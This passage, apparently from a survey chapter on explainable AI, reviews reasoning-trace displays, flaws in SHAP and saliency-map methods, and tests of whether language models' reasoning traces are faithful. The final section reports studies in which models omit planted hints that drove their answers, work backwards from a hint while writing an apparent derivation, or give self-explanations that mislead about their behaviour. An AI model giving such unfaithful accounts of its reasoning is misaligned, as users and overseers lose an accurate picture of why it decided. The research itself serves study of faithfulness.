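The visual puzzles had the opposite pattern. People found the maps more engaging and helpful than text, but made worse decisions with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced real checking, and that this made flawed reasoning more credible. The response times fit the first claim, since people spent 28 seconds per question with a map and 37 with text. The second claim is less well supported, because the increase in accepted wrong answers was not statistically significant. The increase in rejected right answers was clearer. People may have had trouble using the maps to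 check anything.

### Does the diagram fit the task?

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an idea from Larkin and Simon, that a diagram helps when its structure matches the problem's. For a verbal puzzle, each box in the map holds one inference and each line shows what that inference rests on, which is what the reader has to check. The evidence in a visual puzzle is in the picture, but the map turns it into labels such as "left size: M-S-L cycle", which the reader has to decode while keeping the grid of shapes in mind. Many participants, including over a quarter of those who had text, asked for highlights on the picture itself.

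This cannot be the whole explanation, because the text also described the picture in words, and people did much better with it. People using the map may also have done worse because they read less of the argument. The map showed shortened labels and revealed the full statement only when the user pointed at a box, whereas the text version showed every statement in full. The experiment changed the layout and the amount of visible text together, so it cannot separate their effects.

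Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea of fit. A school maths problem consists of quantities and operations, which a graph represents directly, and the graph group scored highest. But the interactive text and code groups scored nearly as high, so fit may not have been the main reason for the improvement. The students also gave the graph the highest overall satisfaction rating, whereas Graphionale's users, who worked on verbal puzzles, did not. The maths graphs were small, which may explain the difference.

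ReTrace's results suggest that a display also has to fit the user's question. People could see from the drawings how much of the reasoning was checking, but the timeline did not help them find the step where the model became confident. Felder and Miller had also tried a diagram of boxes and arrows with four experts. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred the timeline and the nested blocks. In dense traces, the crossing lines offered no advantage over a clear reading order, so the researchers dropped the diagram.

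Neither of these studies used visual puzzles, so they cannot confirm the finding that argument maps did harm on those puzzles. A direct test would compare text, an argument map and a version that marks the relevant shapes on the puzzle itself.

### Marking faulty steps

In the experiments so far, people had to find mistakes unaided. ReasonDiag tries to find them first, in four stages:

1. A language model decides which steps make a claim that can be checked. "Let me think about this" does not.
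2. It lists the earlier steps that each of these claims rests on.
3. For claims about the world, a fact-checking program searches the web for evidence for and against. It also flags a claim if the sources conflict or if it finds none.
4. For logical steps, a language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, and the solver Z3 checks them.

The logic check should flag step 4 in applicant A's trace, "So the bank would approve", because step 3 establishes only one of the two requirements.

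The display places the steps along a line and colours faulty ones red. Red arcs lead forward from a faulty step to later steps that depend on it. Grey arcs lead back from a step that expresses doubt to the step in doubt. In a second view, a red outline marks a step that looks sound but depends on a faulty one. Step 7 of A's trace would have no red outline, because it doesn't depend on step 4. A would see that the model made a mistake that did not affect the answer.

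One participant, a mathematics student, used the display on a trace of 97 steps. She began at the final answer, which had a red outline, and followed the red lines back to the source of the error, a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing that digit by one. Another participant found a trace about baseball statistics in which the model first qualified a figure with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, although it had found no new evidence.

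#### False alarms

Chen and colleagues tested the error detection on 13 traces in which people had labelled the mistakes. On average, it found 80% of the faulty steps in a trace, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were faulty. When GPT-5 was just asked to judge each sentence, it found 66% of the faulty steps, and 43% of its flags were correct. The researchers accept more false alarms because users may have to go back to searching the whole trace if a mistake is missed.

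A single false alarm can set off many others. One trace contained the true claim that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers, which are sums of the form 1 + 2 + … + n. For example, 3 + 4 + 5 equals (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) − (1 + 2). But the fact-checker mistook a different claim on the web for a refutation, which led to 18 flagged steps in a row. Across all the traces, 44% of false alarms had spread from an earlier one.

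The arcs can help here, because a user who finds the first flag mistaken can dismiss the steps flagged only because of it. However, the user has to know enough to recognise the mistake. Someone who has never heard of triangular numbers would probably believe the red marks.

Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps and 5.44 for how clearly it showed errors spreading. One said it was impossible to tell which steps were connected once many lines crossed. The study had no comparison group that read plain text, so it does not show whether the display helped people find more mistakes or find them faster.

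### Choosing a display

Some evidence supports dividing a long trace into phases with short summaries. ReTrace's nested blocks are a better starting point than its timeline, since they reduced workload and did not make it harder to find a particular step. Users should still be able to open the original text in case a summary is wrong, although none of these studies tested how often people do so.

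Showing the problem beside the solution and using consistent colours seem worthwhile when the user has to check a short calculation. Zhou and colleagues tested these features only together, so a designer can't tell which could be left out. An argument map is worth trying for difficult verbal reasoning, where over-reliance is the main concern. Applicant A's question is simple enough for a sentence or two of text. For reasoning about a picture, such as a medical scan, Graphionale's results are a reason to avoid an abstract map, though its puzzles were very different from scans.

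Designers should not choose between displays by asking people which one they like. In Graphionale, people preferred text for verbal puzzles and maps for visual ones, but the other display was better in both cases.

If a bank added automatic error marks to its chatbot's reasoning, and they were as accurate as ReasonDiag's, about seven in ten would be false alarms, so "check this step" would be a more accurate label than "error".

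## Testing charts and heat maps against the model

Applicant A's SHAP chart has a bar of −0.042 for high debt, although the bad record alone guarantees the refusal. If A pays off the debt because of that bar and reapplies, the bank will refuse A again.

The record at least has the longest bar in A's chart. Létoffé and colleagues give an example in which the input that determines the output would have the shortest bar. Their decision tree has three inputs. If input 1 is 1, the tree returns 1 whatever the other inputs are. If input 1 is 0, the tree returns 0 in four of the six possible cases, 4 in one and 7 in the other. They explain a case in which input 1 is 1, so it alone determines the output. Its SHAP score is 0, while input 2 scores +0.083 and input 3 scores −0.5.

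The zero comes from positive and negative changes that cancel out:

| Already known | Average output before input 1 is known | After | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.417 | 1 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| input 2 | 1.667 | 1 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| input 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| inputs 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

Input 3 gets its −0.5 because its value rules out the 4 and the 7, which lowers the average. But the tree can only return those numbers when input 1 is 0, and here it is not. Létoffé and colleagues also built continuous models with the same problem, so the problem is not limited to models whose output jumps.

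### Is the score wrong?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it measures average effects. Across all eight kinds of applicant, high debt goes with fewer approvals, and A's debt bar reflects that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes little sense, because each defines importance differently.

SHAP's critics reject this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They point out that earlier work justified the scores on the grounds that they would reflect any effect an input had on the output, yet an input that determines the output can score zero. Another possible defence is that a score's sign shows which way an input pushed the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that an irrelevant input plays no role in setting or changing the prediction, so it cannot have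 pushed it either way.

The arithmetic is correct, and an auditor studying the bank's applicants as a group might want an average effect. But A asked about one refusal, so it would be a mistake to print the debt bar under the heading "reasons for your refusal".

The critics' own proposal keeps Shapley's formula but changes what it divides up. Instead of the model's average output, v(S) is 1 if the facts in S guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. For the two applicants, this gives:

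| Applicant | Method | Record | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | SHAP | −0.417 | +0.083 | −0.042 |
| A | corrected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | SHAP | −0.208 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| B | corrected | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

With the corrected scores, A has one bar. B has three, because each fact belongs to one of B's sufficient reasons. The scores still don't show that B needs two changes.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 11 datasets by measuring how well the top five inputs matched, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The average ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises. They conclude that the scores have essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the datasets but too strong for the irises. For complex models, their software checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases, so an input that scores 0 could still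 matter in a case outside the sample.

### Why a score may not predict behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) proves that the problem extends beyond SHAP. The result covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one. For moderately rich families of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves.

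Two models with a single input illustrate the problem. Suppose three incomes are equally common and the applicant earns 20,000.

| Income | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Income has a SHAP score of +0.1 in both models, since the applicant's score of 0.6 is 0.1 above the average. But a raise to 30,000 would increase the applicant's score to 0.8 in the first model and reduce it to 0.1 in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. Here, one run with an income of 30,000 is enough to show the effect of the raise.

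The theorem shows only that the scores can fail. The bank can rule out the second model if it can guarantee that more income never lowers an applicant's score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) extends the argument to other kinds of explanation. It proves that counterfactuals reveal nothing reliable about a model that could be any smooth function, but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. It also conjectures that explanations of single decisions can be useful in every case only if the model is already simple. A chart doesn't show whether the model meets such conditions, so someone has to test the explanation against the model.

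### Scrambling the model's weights

One test destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its heat maps change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced it in this form:

1. Make a heat map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until all the weights are random.
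4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second version, they trained a new network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. A map that stays the same for both networks cannot explain the relationship between images and their true labels, because the new network never learned that relationship.

Grad-CAM passed, as did plain gradient maps, which show how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced almost the same map whether the network was trained or random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, the combined version that brought out the cat's stripes. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores changed completely, but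 the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had become random. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the random network's map for a real explanation.

Later work showed that the test can give good scores to uninformative maps and poor scores to faithful ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps are never alike. It also showed that faithful maps may rightly look similar before and after the upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a random upper layer can't respond to it either, so the lake should stay dark in both maps.

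The result also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers put two objects in each image and trained networks to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's maps.

Recent studies still use the test, with mixed results. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose maps look like edge drawings, so its developers checked whether the maps depended on the network by scrambling all its weights and repeating the procedure on 100 photographs. The correlation between old and new maps was only 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by 4%, so the maps clearly did depend on the network. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the researchers scrambled only the last three layers, and the maps from one method hardly changed, with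 a rank correlation of about 1.00. That method may ignore the network, or it may mainly reflect the earlier layers.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, compares maps from the trained network with maps from five random networks. It also compares both kinds of map with the raw input, a useful control that shows whether a map is little more than a copy of the input. Integrated Gradients did well in these tests, which is further evidence that a method's result on photographs may not carry over to other data.

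If a method fails the test, that is a reason to investigate it before using it to find faults in a network. Passing shows only that the method's maps depend on the network's weights, and the maps may still highlight the wrong things.

### Planting a shortcut

To test whether a method highlights the features a model relies on, researchers need a model for which they already know those features. They can create one by adding a shortcut to the training data, such as a mark that appears mostly on one class of image. If the network learns to rely on the mark, a faithful heat map should highlight it.

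This test needs a comparison that earlier demonstrations often lacked. In a well-known case from 2019, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, which seemed to show that the network had used the watermark to recognise horses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a heat map would highlight a watermark even if the network had not used it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures. The third had no watermarks.

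The table gives the chance that a network would rate a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| none | 85% | 87% | 90% |

The first row shows that those networks had learned the shortcut, since they did worse once the watermark stopped being a clue. But the heat maps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network, including those trained on pictures without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while the network's training explained at most 3%.

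Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, but not Grad-CAM or LIME. They also ignored whether scores were positive or negative, which may have hidden some differences between the networks. Even so, a bright watermark on one of these maps is poor evidence that a network relies on it. LIME's result for the word "Posting" was more convincing because the researchers could confirm the quirk in the training data.

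Another design varies how common the shortcut is in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a small patch as a false clue for "dog" and measured what share of the brightest 10% of pixels fell inside it. The share rose as the patch became more common. A faithful method should show this rise, but a more common patch is also easier to highlight by accident. Training a network with the patch equally often on every class would help to separate the two explanations.

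Some tests treat the object in an image as the right answer and measure how much of the heat map falls on it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent gain from larger networks by this standard. But a network may have used the background, and a faithful map should then miss the object. Baer, Zhang and colleagues note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that artificial data has the same problem, because a model can be highly accurate without using the intended clues.

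### Removing the highlighted inputs

If an explanation has picked out the inputs that mattered, changing those inputs should alter the output more than changing others. A removal test checks this by replacing inputs with a neutral value one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and running the model after each replacement to record how quickly the output changes.

For A, replacing the bad record with a clean one changes the decision at the first step, while replacing high debt with low debt does not change it. The test therefore shows that the debt bar is misleading. For B, no single replacement changes the decision, so each one has to be kept while the next is made. The decision changes at the second step if the order is record, income, debt, but only at the third if it is income, debt, record.

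Photographs have no obvious neutral value to replace the highlighted pixels with. A grey square or a blurred patch creates an image unlike those the network was trained on, and the output may change for that reason alone. Baer and colleagues report that results can depend on the replacement and that different versions of the test can disagree. One alternative is to remove the highlighted pixels from all the training images and train a new network on the altered images. This avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but the new network may learn to use other pixels, and it is not the one that made the original decision.

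Removal tests can also contradict the scrambling test. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than both when the weights are scrambled. A team that ran only one of these tests could choose a method that does badly on the other.

Even a correct result may mislead a user. Suppose a bank records each applicant's total income, including bonuses, and also the bonus alone. Only regular pay predicts repayment, and bonuses are random. A good model will subtract the bonus from the total, so removing the bonus will make its predictions worse. Statisticians call the bonus a suppressor because the model uses it to correct another input, although it has no connection with repayment itself. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals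 and removal tests all assign importance to such inputs. This is faithful to the model, which does use the bonus, but a loan officer would be wrong to conclude that people with bonuses are less likely to repay.

### Repeating the explanation

Two almost identical applicants would normally expect similar explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes calculating SHAP scores for the 50 people most similar to a given person and showing how much the scores vary. In one of its medical examples, patients of nearly the same age had age scores with opposite signs, which a doctor who saw only one of those scores could not have known.

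An unstable explanation can still be faithful. SHAP scores add up to the output, so if the output jumps between two similar people, at least one score must jump too. Advice should also change suddenly in some cases. Suppose B owes 9,000 and must mend the record and either cut the debt to 5,000 or raise income to 30,000. If B earns 25,500, repaying 4,000 is the smaller change, but if B earns 26,500, a raise of 3,500 is smaller.

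The paper therefore suggests giving users a card that states how far an explanation holds. In its loan example, the advice is to increase savings to 100 German marks. According to the card, this advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or more dependants could change the decision. The provider can use the model to work out these limits, which the applicant could only guess.

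A stricter test is to train the model again from a different random starting point and compare the heat maps. *Signal or noise?* applies this test to networks that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between their heat maps averaged only 0.52, and was 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm. Each map might be faithful to its own network, since two networks can use different parts of the same recording. But a doctor should not treat one network's map as evidence of which parts matter medically.

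Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that some instability is unavoidable when ranking closely related inputs, and they checked the proof in Lean. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are so closely related that a good model can rely on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces one that relies more on the ratio. Any fixed ranking of the two is wrong about one of these models. To avoid this error, a ranking method must rank the inputs differently for different models or treat them as tied.

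In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 models, which reduces reversals to less than 1%, and reporting a tie where neither input is consistently ahead. That would suit an auditor who wants to know what such models tend to use, but not A, because a single model refused A's loan and its reasons may differ from the average. The theorem also concerns rankings over many people, so it does not show that A's own chart would change.

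### Comparing methods with one another

Because no single test is conclusive, a team may try several explanation methods and trust the results they share, though the methods often produce quite different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between such explanations was below 0.5.

Some disagreements disappear when the methods use the same baseline, since changing the baseline alone changed A's debt bar. If two methods still conflict after a team matches their settings, the team can run the model to check the claim on which they differ.

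Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods can share a fault. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested highlighted the watermark, even for networks that had learned nothing from it. A developer can also design a model so that explanation methods give misleading results.

### A checklist before showing an explanation

1. Write down what the user is likely to conclude, such as "paying off the debt would help", and run the model to see whether it is true.
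2. State the baseline and how the software fills in missing inputs.
3. For a heat map, scramble the weights and compare the new map with both the old map and the original image.
4. Plant a shortcut in one model's training data and make it uninformative in another's. The explanations should differ.
5. Remove the highlighted inputs, try more than one kind of replacement, and compare the effect with removing the same number of inputs at random.
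6. Repeat the explanation for similar cases and retrained models, and report ties instead of forcing a ranking.
7. If the user needs a guarantee, compute a sufficient reason or a minimal change set instead of relying on a score.

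## Testing a language model's account of its own answer

Suppose the bank replaces the loan model with a language model that reads each application, writes a reasoning trace and then decides. It refuses applicant A, who asks why. The bank could show A the trace, or it could have the language model write an explanation afterwards. The two texts may look alike, but only the trace can have affected the decision, because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. The later explanation may still describe accurately what did affect the decision.

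A language model's account of its own answer may be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that looked inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.) The model combined a calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, but didn't mention the lookup.

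Researchers can test the reasoning a model writes before its answer by changing that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model explains its answer afterwards, they can only check whether the explanation fits how the model behaves.

### Adding a hint to the question

The bank could take an application that its language model approves, add the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one", and run the model again. If the model now refuses the application, the added sentence made the difference, and an account that doesn't mention it omits the deciding factor. Applications that the model still approves don't count, because the added sentence may not have influenced those decisions.

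Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position and justified whichever option they had picked. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

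In one example, the model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote several steps that looked like a derivation of 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal computation found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

These disclosure rates depend heavily on the hints, the questions and the scoring. Another study that Barez and colleagues cite found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, not 39%. Jia, Benton and Easley (*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, 2026) tested two smaller open models on difficult science questions and found rates of 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A rate from one study is therefore weak evidence of how a bank's model would treat a note in an applicant's file.

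The test is also becoming less useful because, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out, newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Even a model that mentions every planted hint may omit influences that nobody thought to test.

#### Does silence make an account false?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. A language model carries out many calculations in parallel, and any readable summary must omit most of them. A trace could leave out the hint and still describe steps that helped produce the answer.

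They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. In one of their other tests on the same traces, they replaced the whole trace with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% for one model. So some of the traces that failed the hint test had contributed to the answer.

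They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. In the bank's case, the calculation might look like this:

| File the model reads | Trace the model reads | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| without the note | written without the note | 0.10 |
| with the note | written without the note | 0.40 |
| without the note | written with the note | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the effect through the trace is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, the hint was "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option. The effect through the trace was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though none of the traces mentioned the professor. The objection is weaker for hints hidden in the question's formatting code, where the direct effect was usually larger. This suggests that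 the trace mostly justified an answer the model had already taken from the hint.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They take the rise with k as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But the chance can be high even when few traces mention the hint. If 2 out of 10 traces mention it, the chance of finding at least one mention among 5 of them is 78%, but A applies once and sees only one trace, which has a 20% chance of mentioning it.

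The language model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The findings held when the two main tests were repeated on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

The objection is correct that the rest of a trace can still be relevant when the trace omits a hint, but this doesn't help A much. Suppose the manager's note led the model to write that A's income looked unstable, and that sentence led to the refusal. The trace would have contributed to the decision, but A would dispute the claim about income and never learn about the note.

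### Editing the trace

A more direct test is to change the trace and let the model answer again. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe four common edits:

- Cut the trace short and ask for the answer at once.
- Put a mistake into one step and let the model write the rest.
- Reword the first part without changing its meaning, and let the model write the rest.
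- Replace the whole trace with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

If the model relies on the trace's content, its answer should change after the first, second and fourth edits and stay the same after rewording. Recent studies measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, which also detects effects too small to change the answer.

In the seven-step trace about applicant A's debt, step 4 is the conclusion that paying off the debt would be enough. Step 6 adds that the record would still be bad, and the trace ends with a refusal. If researchers cut the trace after step 4 and the model answers "approve", the later steps changed its answer. If it still answers "refuse", it can reach that answer without them.

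A model may have been using a reasoning step even if deleting that step leaves its answer unchanged. Language models often have several ways to reach an answer, and when a researcher blocks one, the model can use another. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace that explains why the square root of 144 is 12. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" did not change the answer, perhaps because the model had also memorised the answer.

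A changed answer is also ambiguous. An edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange. Replacing the trace with dots raises another problem, because the dots themselves can help. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which extra meaningless symbols let models solve problems they had previously failed, apparently by allowing more computation. Some of the benefit of a long trace may therefore be unrelated to its content.

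Researchers can also change the model instead of the text. They train it to forget the knowledge behind one step, then ask the question again without a reasoning trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that knowledge. This method avoids strange text, but it can only test knowledge that the trace mentions.

These tests do not always agree with the hint test. Jia and colleagues compared two models, and Qwen3-8B was the more faithful on the hint test because it mentioned hints far more often. But it was the less faithful when they prevented the models from using their traces while answering, because its answers shifted less.

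### Measuring how much each step mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid unnatural text by letting the model continue its own trace many times. They stop the trace after a given step, generate 50 continuations and count how many reach the original final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share:

importance of step a = P(original answer | trace up to and including a) − P(original answer | trace before a)

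For applicant A's question, the results might be:

| Trace up to | Share of continuations that end in "refuse" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| before step 1 | 0.60 | |
| step 1: A's three facts | 0.60 | 0 |
| step 2: the bank's two requirements | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| step 3: low debt would meet the second requirement | 0.44 | −0.18 |
| step 4: so the bank would approve | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| step 5: wait, income already meets it | 0.78 | +0.38 |
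| step 6: the record would still be bad | 0.98 | +0.20 |
| step 7: so the bank would still refuse | 1.00 | +0.02 |

Step 5 mattered most, although a reader might have chosen step 6, which contains the actual reason. Once the model had written "wait", it usually went on to find the problem with the record. With only 50 continuations, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, so Du and colleagues count a step as important only if they are at least 95% sure that it changed the share by more than 0.1.

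In one trace on a geometry problem, the model checked its work twice in nearly the same words. The first check, for an error in setting up the problem, did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, for an error in the coordinates of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed. Training a model for this task helped a lot on traces with wrong final answers but much less on traces with right ones. People may do no better, since participants in Levy and colleagues' study barely beat guessing when asked which earlier step had influenced a later one. A display that marks every "let me check" as a correction will therefore give some empty checks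 the same prominence as decisive ones.

The method also shows when a trace adds little. The smallest model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in about a quarter of its responses with its reasoning mode off, and in 61% with it on. Most of the improvement came from problems that the model could effectively solve before writing anything, and there were few extra problems where a correct answer went from unlikely to likely during the trace. The models were small and worked on mathematics, so the shares may be very different for a large model that reads loan files.

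A model's internal states can provide more information than its text about whether its reasoning traces are faithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal states as the model wrote. Across five sets of traces from the model Qwen3, the detector distinguished faithful from unfaithful traces with an average accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 58% for a language model that read only the text and 50% for guessing. Applicants and most outside auditors cannot use such a detector because they have no access to the model's internal states.

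### Predicting the model's other answers

None of these tests measures whether an account is useful to the person who reads it. The normalised simulatability gain comes closer, because it measures how much an explanation improves predictions of the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calculates it in four steps:

1. A language model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
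2. A predictor sees the case and the answer, and predicts what the model will say about a similar case.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the question about the similar case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

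If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If accuracy fell from 70% to 64%, the gain would be −0.20, meaning that the explanations misled the predictors. The gain can be misleading when predictors already do well. An improvement from 95% to 96% gives a gain of 0.20, although only one more prediction in a hundred is correct.

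The choice of similar cases matters as much as the formula. Suppose the bank's model outputs the explanation "I refused you because of your payment record" for applicant B. A predictor would then expect B to get the loan with a clean record. If the model still refused B with a clean record and the same income and debt, the test would count an error. But the test would miss this fault in the explanation if the similar cases never included a clean record. The researchers took their cases from real datasets and paired people who differed in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain.

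They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. The conclusion was the same when predictors read reasoning traces instead of explanations meant for users.

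The gain varied widely by task, at 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, anyone who believed this explanation would have expected it to drive on again, but it swerved and killed the men.

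#### Do models explain themselves better than others could?

An explanation might help only because it gives a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

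The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small compared with the total gain. In every family, an outside model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with outsiders'. A capable outsider who saw only the case and the answer could therefore provide most of what predictors learned.

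#### When people make the predictions

The predictors in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested 28 people on a similar task. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 0.05. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but they could also mislead. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't indicate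 what the model will say.

In the same study, language models improved far more than people did, by an average of about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These models could decline to guess, so part of the improvement may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. This is low for a yes/no task, so the 18-model results may not apply to bank customers.

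The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the readers alone. GPT-4 is an older model, and the questions tested general knowledge, where a follow-up can depend on facts the explanation never mentions. The two-point difference is also uncertain because the study had 28 participants. Giving the 18-model test to ordinary readers would largely settle whether the readers account for the gap.

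Hong and Roth also compared traces with explanations written afterwards, using language models as readers. The later explanations did slightly better for both the stronger reader (15.6 points against 14.9) and the weaker one (31.5 against 30.2). For someone who only wants to know what the model would do in similar cases, the longer trace may offer no advantage.

### Does reasoning text explain an answer?

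*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which both have Noah Siegel as an author, use different standards for explanations, so their conclusions are less opposed than their titles suggest.

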